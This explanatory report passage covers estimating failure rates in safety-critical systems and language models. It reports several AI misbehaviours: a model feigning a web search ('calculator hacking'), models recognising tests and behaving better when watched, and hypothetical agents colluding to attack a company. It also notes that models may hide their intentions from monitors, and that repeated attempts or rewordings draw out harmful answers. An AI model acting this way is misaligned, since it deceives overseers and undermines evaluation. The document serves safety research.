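Designers can also divide the requirement between two systems. Sizewell B, for example, has a separate backup protection system that does not use software. Suppose one system fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 10 million. Testing each system separately would then take about 51,000 tests in total, instead of 46 million. Independence is more plausible for such different technologies than for two versions of a program, but testing the systems separately cannot confirm it.

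The tests also have to represent the emergencies the system could face. Engineers would learn little more from running the same simulated pipe break 4,603 times than from running it once. Zhao and colleagues point out that the established methods for nuclear systems assume that no test fails. If one does, engineers have to repair the software and restart the tests, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

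Driving software as a whole cannot meet these conditions, because it makes decisions many times a second and some crashes are inevitable. A car's backup stopping system is a better candidate because it acts only on demand, though after each update engineers would have to check that their tests still represented the situations that trigger it.

### When past service counts as proof

Makers of safety equipment sometimes argue that a component is "proven in use". Zhao and colleagues note that such arguments are part of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling. IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four levels by how rarely they must fail. The table shows how much failure-free use it would take to confirm each level's upper limit on failures with 99% confidence.

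| Level | Limit for systems that act on demand | Demands needed | Limit for systems that act continuously | Hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 44 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 459 | 1 per million hours | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 1 per 10 million hours | 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 1 per 100 million hours | 460 million |

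One device would take about 53,000 years to reach 460 million hours, so only a component with very many units in use could qualify for the highest continuous level this way. Most developers instead rely on the design and testing practices that the standard recommends for each level. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following those practices proved about a system's reliability.

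Past service supports a safety claim only if the component is the same version, or if engineers can show that the changes do not affect safety. The new use must also be similar to the old one. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software, which had worked on Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

Railway engineers deal with this by separating evidence about a product from evidence about each installation. A manufacturer may be able to reuse a signalling computer's operating record as evidence at a new station, but engineers still have to check that the computer has the right data for that station's tracks and signals. Past use at a quiet junction may also provide little evidence of how the computer handles combinations of train movements that occur only at a busy terminal.

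The failure record must be complete as well. If users report only half of all dangerous failures, a record with no reports has to cover twice as many hours to support the same claim. The record should also separate kinds of failure, since a fault that turns a railway signal red may only delay trains, while one that leaves it green could cause a collision.

Robotaxi software would have difficulty meeting these conditions. Suppose a company with a fleet the size of Waymo's releases new software every month, and its cars average 15 miles per hour. Each version would have about a million hours on the road before being replaced. Even with no dangerous failures, a million hours would be enough for level 1 but not level 2. Expanding to new cities and freeways would also change how the software is used, and remote staff might prevent some failures from appearing in the crash record.

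Engineers can sometimes show that an update to conventional software does not affect its safety functions, for example when it changes only a display. This is much harder after retraining a neural network, because retraining can also change how the network behaves in situations where the developers intended no change.

### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is introducing rules for machine learning in stages. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 it released draft guidance that also covers its most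 automated category of AI and systems that learn by trial and error.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says developers should define the conditions in which a system will work, show that its data represents those conditions, and test how it handles unusual inputs. They also need to control which version is in use and watch for declining performance after the system enters service. EASA says that using AI cannot lower safety expectations. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether people could realistically do what the design requires of them in an emergency. By that standard, the FAA's assumption about 737 MAX crews would have needed the same scrutiny.

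The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan for developing guidance and does not set detailed certification requirements. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour stays fixed until somebody updates it, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while in use. Engineers can at least run a stable set of tests on a learned system, but a learning system could change during a flight and no longer match the version they tested.

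## Counting failures in general-purpose AI systems

A flight computer has a few defined functions, but people can ask a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for almost anything. Developers also use these models to build agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A thousand airliners would need 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours, but language models handle 3 billion queries within days. Developers can log what happens and use the logs to measure common failures, but the logs are much weaker evidence that disasters will be rare.

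### Failure rates in real conversations

A false or dangerous answer is harder to detect than a crash because it looks much like any other text. A person or another model has to judge each answer, and the judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of every 100,000 answers, and the judge catches all 4 but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good answers. The judge would report about 14 cases per 100,000 answers, and about 10 of them would be false alarms.

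The failure rate also depends on whether the analyst counts answers, conversations or runs. If each answer has a 1 in 3,000 chance of failure, a conversation with 20 answers has about a 1 in 150 chance of containing at least one failure. An agent that rewrites a company's software may take hundreds of actions in one run, so its failures per run are not comparable with those of an agent that books a table.

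OpenAI has published failure rates from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the results with the forecast. The table gives some of their rates of disallowed content per 100,000 answers.

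| Kind of content | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The sample for GPT-5.4 contained about 700,000 answers, so chance has little effect on the rates of the more common failures. The rate for hate corresponds to about 273 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 44 per 100,000, which is more precise than most robotaxi statistics.

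The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, the rate of a given kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused problems before, did so in seven. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that its rates would match GPT-5.2's.

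Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 answers. In these cases, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

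OpenAI employees chose the categories, supplied the data and used the company's own models as graders. They registered their forecasts publicly, though they revised them after GPT-5.4's release and before looking at the results. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally lack access to such evidence. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is therefore accurate enough for a rough outside check on common failures.

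### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a sample of 700,000 answers is small compared with a day's use. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations and found none. They calculated that their search would probably have found any new kind that occurred at least once in 35,000 answers, assuming their audit caught every kind that appeared ten times or more. A slightly rarer failure could still happen almost 29,000 times in a billion answers.

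In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a sample that contains none. Most of them worked at Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing one. Researchers can measure that chance, p, by repeating the query or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to words.

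The method then draws on extreme value theory, as the near-miss calculations for cars do. It gives each query a score, ψ, which rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the share S that score above ψ often follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 22,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance. Then −ln p has dropped from 10 to 8, so each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.8.

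| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces harm |
| --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 170 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

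Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because finding the chance of any harmful answer requires many repeated attempts. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of attempts with importance sampling, the method that makes dangerous cut-ins more frequent in driving simulators. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary repetition, and could estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems.

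They also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among queries they had set aside, and the forecasts were good. But the test was easy, because the set-aside queries were only a little over twice as numerous as the sampled ones, and both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

In a harder test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested. The sample and the larger set came from the same collection, so a change in what users asked does not explain the error.

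Their analysis suggests two explanations. The risks of the worst prompts may not continue along the straight line, and a small sample may lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In one of their experiments, computer-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Jones and colleagues generated their requests for each substance from a single instruction, which may be why their samples were more representative.

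Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst risks follow the line used to forecast them. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Without a safeguard, however, training improved the forecast partly by making the model more dangerous, and the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer who wanted forecasts to look reliable would also have to show that the risks had not risen.

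### Attackers and open-ended tasks

Other drivers rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, but some users of language models work hard to cause failures. He and colleagues separate conditions that don't respond to a system, such as weather, from those that do, such as people trying to defeat its safeguards. They recommend assessing the second kind by the reasonable worst case. An average over past use would be inadequate because attackers change their methods when they learn what works.

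The chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on how many times a request is repeated. If a harmful request succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a program that makes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced a harmful answer at least once over 10,000 attempts each.

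Small changes in wording can have an even larger effect. For one request, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. The most effective of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, raised it to 19%. If a successful wording spreads online, a model's failure rate could rise suddenly without any change to its software. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, so their forecasts do not cover this scenario.

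A language model also has no equivalent of a robotaxi's mapped service area. OpenAI's published failure rates come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, or other companies' software. A low rate in those conversations is poor evidence about an agent with access to a company's files, much as miles on surface streets are poor evidence about freeways. Users also find new tasks as models become more capable, so next month's riskiest use may be unlike anything in the record.

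Failure is also harder to define. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on testing agents, notes that instructions such as "act helpfully" or "use tools safely" depend too much on context to serve as exact requirements. An agent that deletes old files may be doing its job or destroying evidence. An agent's tools and surroundings also change between runs, and a sequence of actions may be unacceptable even if each action is acceptable on its own.

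### Shared failures, new versions and missing benchmarks

Agents running on the same model can share a fault and may also influence one another. Suppose 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test are meant to work alone but find a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them join an attack on an outside company. If the runs were independent, the failure rate would be 58%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 61%. But the agents acted together, so an analyst should treat the attack as a single common-cause failure. A count of one is compatible with a true rate 40 times lower than the observed rate or nearly six times higher.

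Models also change quickly. The OpenAI study covers four successive models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. For common failures this matters less than it does for cars, because a new model can build up its own record within days. But developers get that record only after release, and for very rare failures it may come too late. Even a single model's record may become outdated, since Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions.

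General-purpose AI systems rarely have a human benchmark for their failure rates. Researchers can compare a medical tool with clinicians who see similar patients, but no group of people answers the mixture of questions that ChatGPT receives. Developers therefore tend to compare each model with its predecessor. This can show whether the new model fails more often, but not whether the earlier failure rate was acceptable. A company could compare AI agents with employees who do the same tasks with the same access, if it recorded the employees' mistakes as carefully as the agents'.

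The average failure rate is least informative when there is no natural limit to the harm a failure can cause. Even a terrible car crash harms a limited number of people, whereas a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus could contribute to far more harm. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 causes a dollar of damage, and one in a billion contributes to a disaster costing $10 billion. The average damage is about $10 per conversation, almost all of it from the disasters. Someone who examined 100 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case they would estimate the average at a tenth of a cent.

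### When a model recognises a test

Developers test for rare disasters before release because they cannot wait for them to happen in use, but a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real work. Williams and colleagues measured signs of such detection in GPT-5.2. They had separate copies of the model classify each record as coming from a test or from real use, and they checked the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested or monitored.

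| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy classified the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (tests for misconduct only) |
| The model reasoned about how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The separate copies mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Their success shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, but it might not do so during a task. The comments in the model's own reasoning are more worrying, and in tests for misconduct they more often appeared to affect its decisions. These results do not show how much recognising the tests affected the model's failure rate.

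The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects 99% of tests. Ten thousand tests would reveal an average of 0.1 failures, compared with ten in the same number of real tasks. More tests of the same kind would give the developer false confidence.

Simulations that start from real conversations reduce this problem. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, all three signs of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to copies of the original code and records of past tool use. They then asked a GPT-5.4 judge to tell which of two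 runs was real and which was simulated. The judge wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it did so only 11.6% of the time. A more capable model might still detect differences that this judge missed.

### Safety cases and staged release

Because failure rates provide so little evidence about disasters, some researchers propose safety cases for general-purpose models. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, these cases often rest on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer might argue that a model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, that safeguards would block such help, or that an agent would not attempt serious harm on its own initiative.

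An argument from inability has an advantage over a failure rate because it does not depend on how many people attack the model or how often they try. But it holds only until a more capable model arrives, and testers may fail to draw out an ability that users later discover. An argument from safeguards depends on monitoring. Williams and colleagues warn that spotting deception often depends on models reasoning in readable text, and that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

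Strigini's warning about prior confidence also applies here, because a developer who is 99% sure that a model cannot contribute to a disaster may still be wrong. Safety cases for language models will need a record of how often such claims turn out to be false, which Littlewood and Strigini found missing in aviation. Few papers study how to keep safety cases up to date. Of the 262 papers in the review by Mirto and colleagues, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system's behaviour stays acceptable over time.

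Staged release lets developers check some of their claims while few people are exposed. Jones et al. suggest running small trials first and then monitoring the riskiest queries during deployment, so that developers can forecast how much longer a release can continue at low risk. For robots and vehicles, He et al. similarly propose that developers prove the risk is below a limit and then lower the limit in steps.

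The arithmetic of robotaxi expansion applies less well to language models. A model could go from 1 million conversations to 1 billion in ten doublings, perhaps within days. A regulator might accept the earlier example's 2.6% risk per doubling for one fatal crash, but probably not for a disaster that kills thousands. Harm may also take months to appear, and a trial with selected customers may leave out the people most likely to attack the model. A developer that releases the model for download cannot take back the copies if a later stage of the expansion goes wrong.

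Williams and colleagues recommend that developers publish the expected rates of the failures they can count before each release, and the actual rates afterwards. Regulators could then judge how far to trust a developer's next forecast, provided the developer also publishes forecasting errors as large as the one on calculator hacking.
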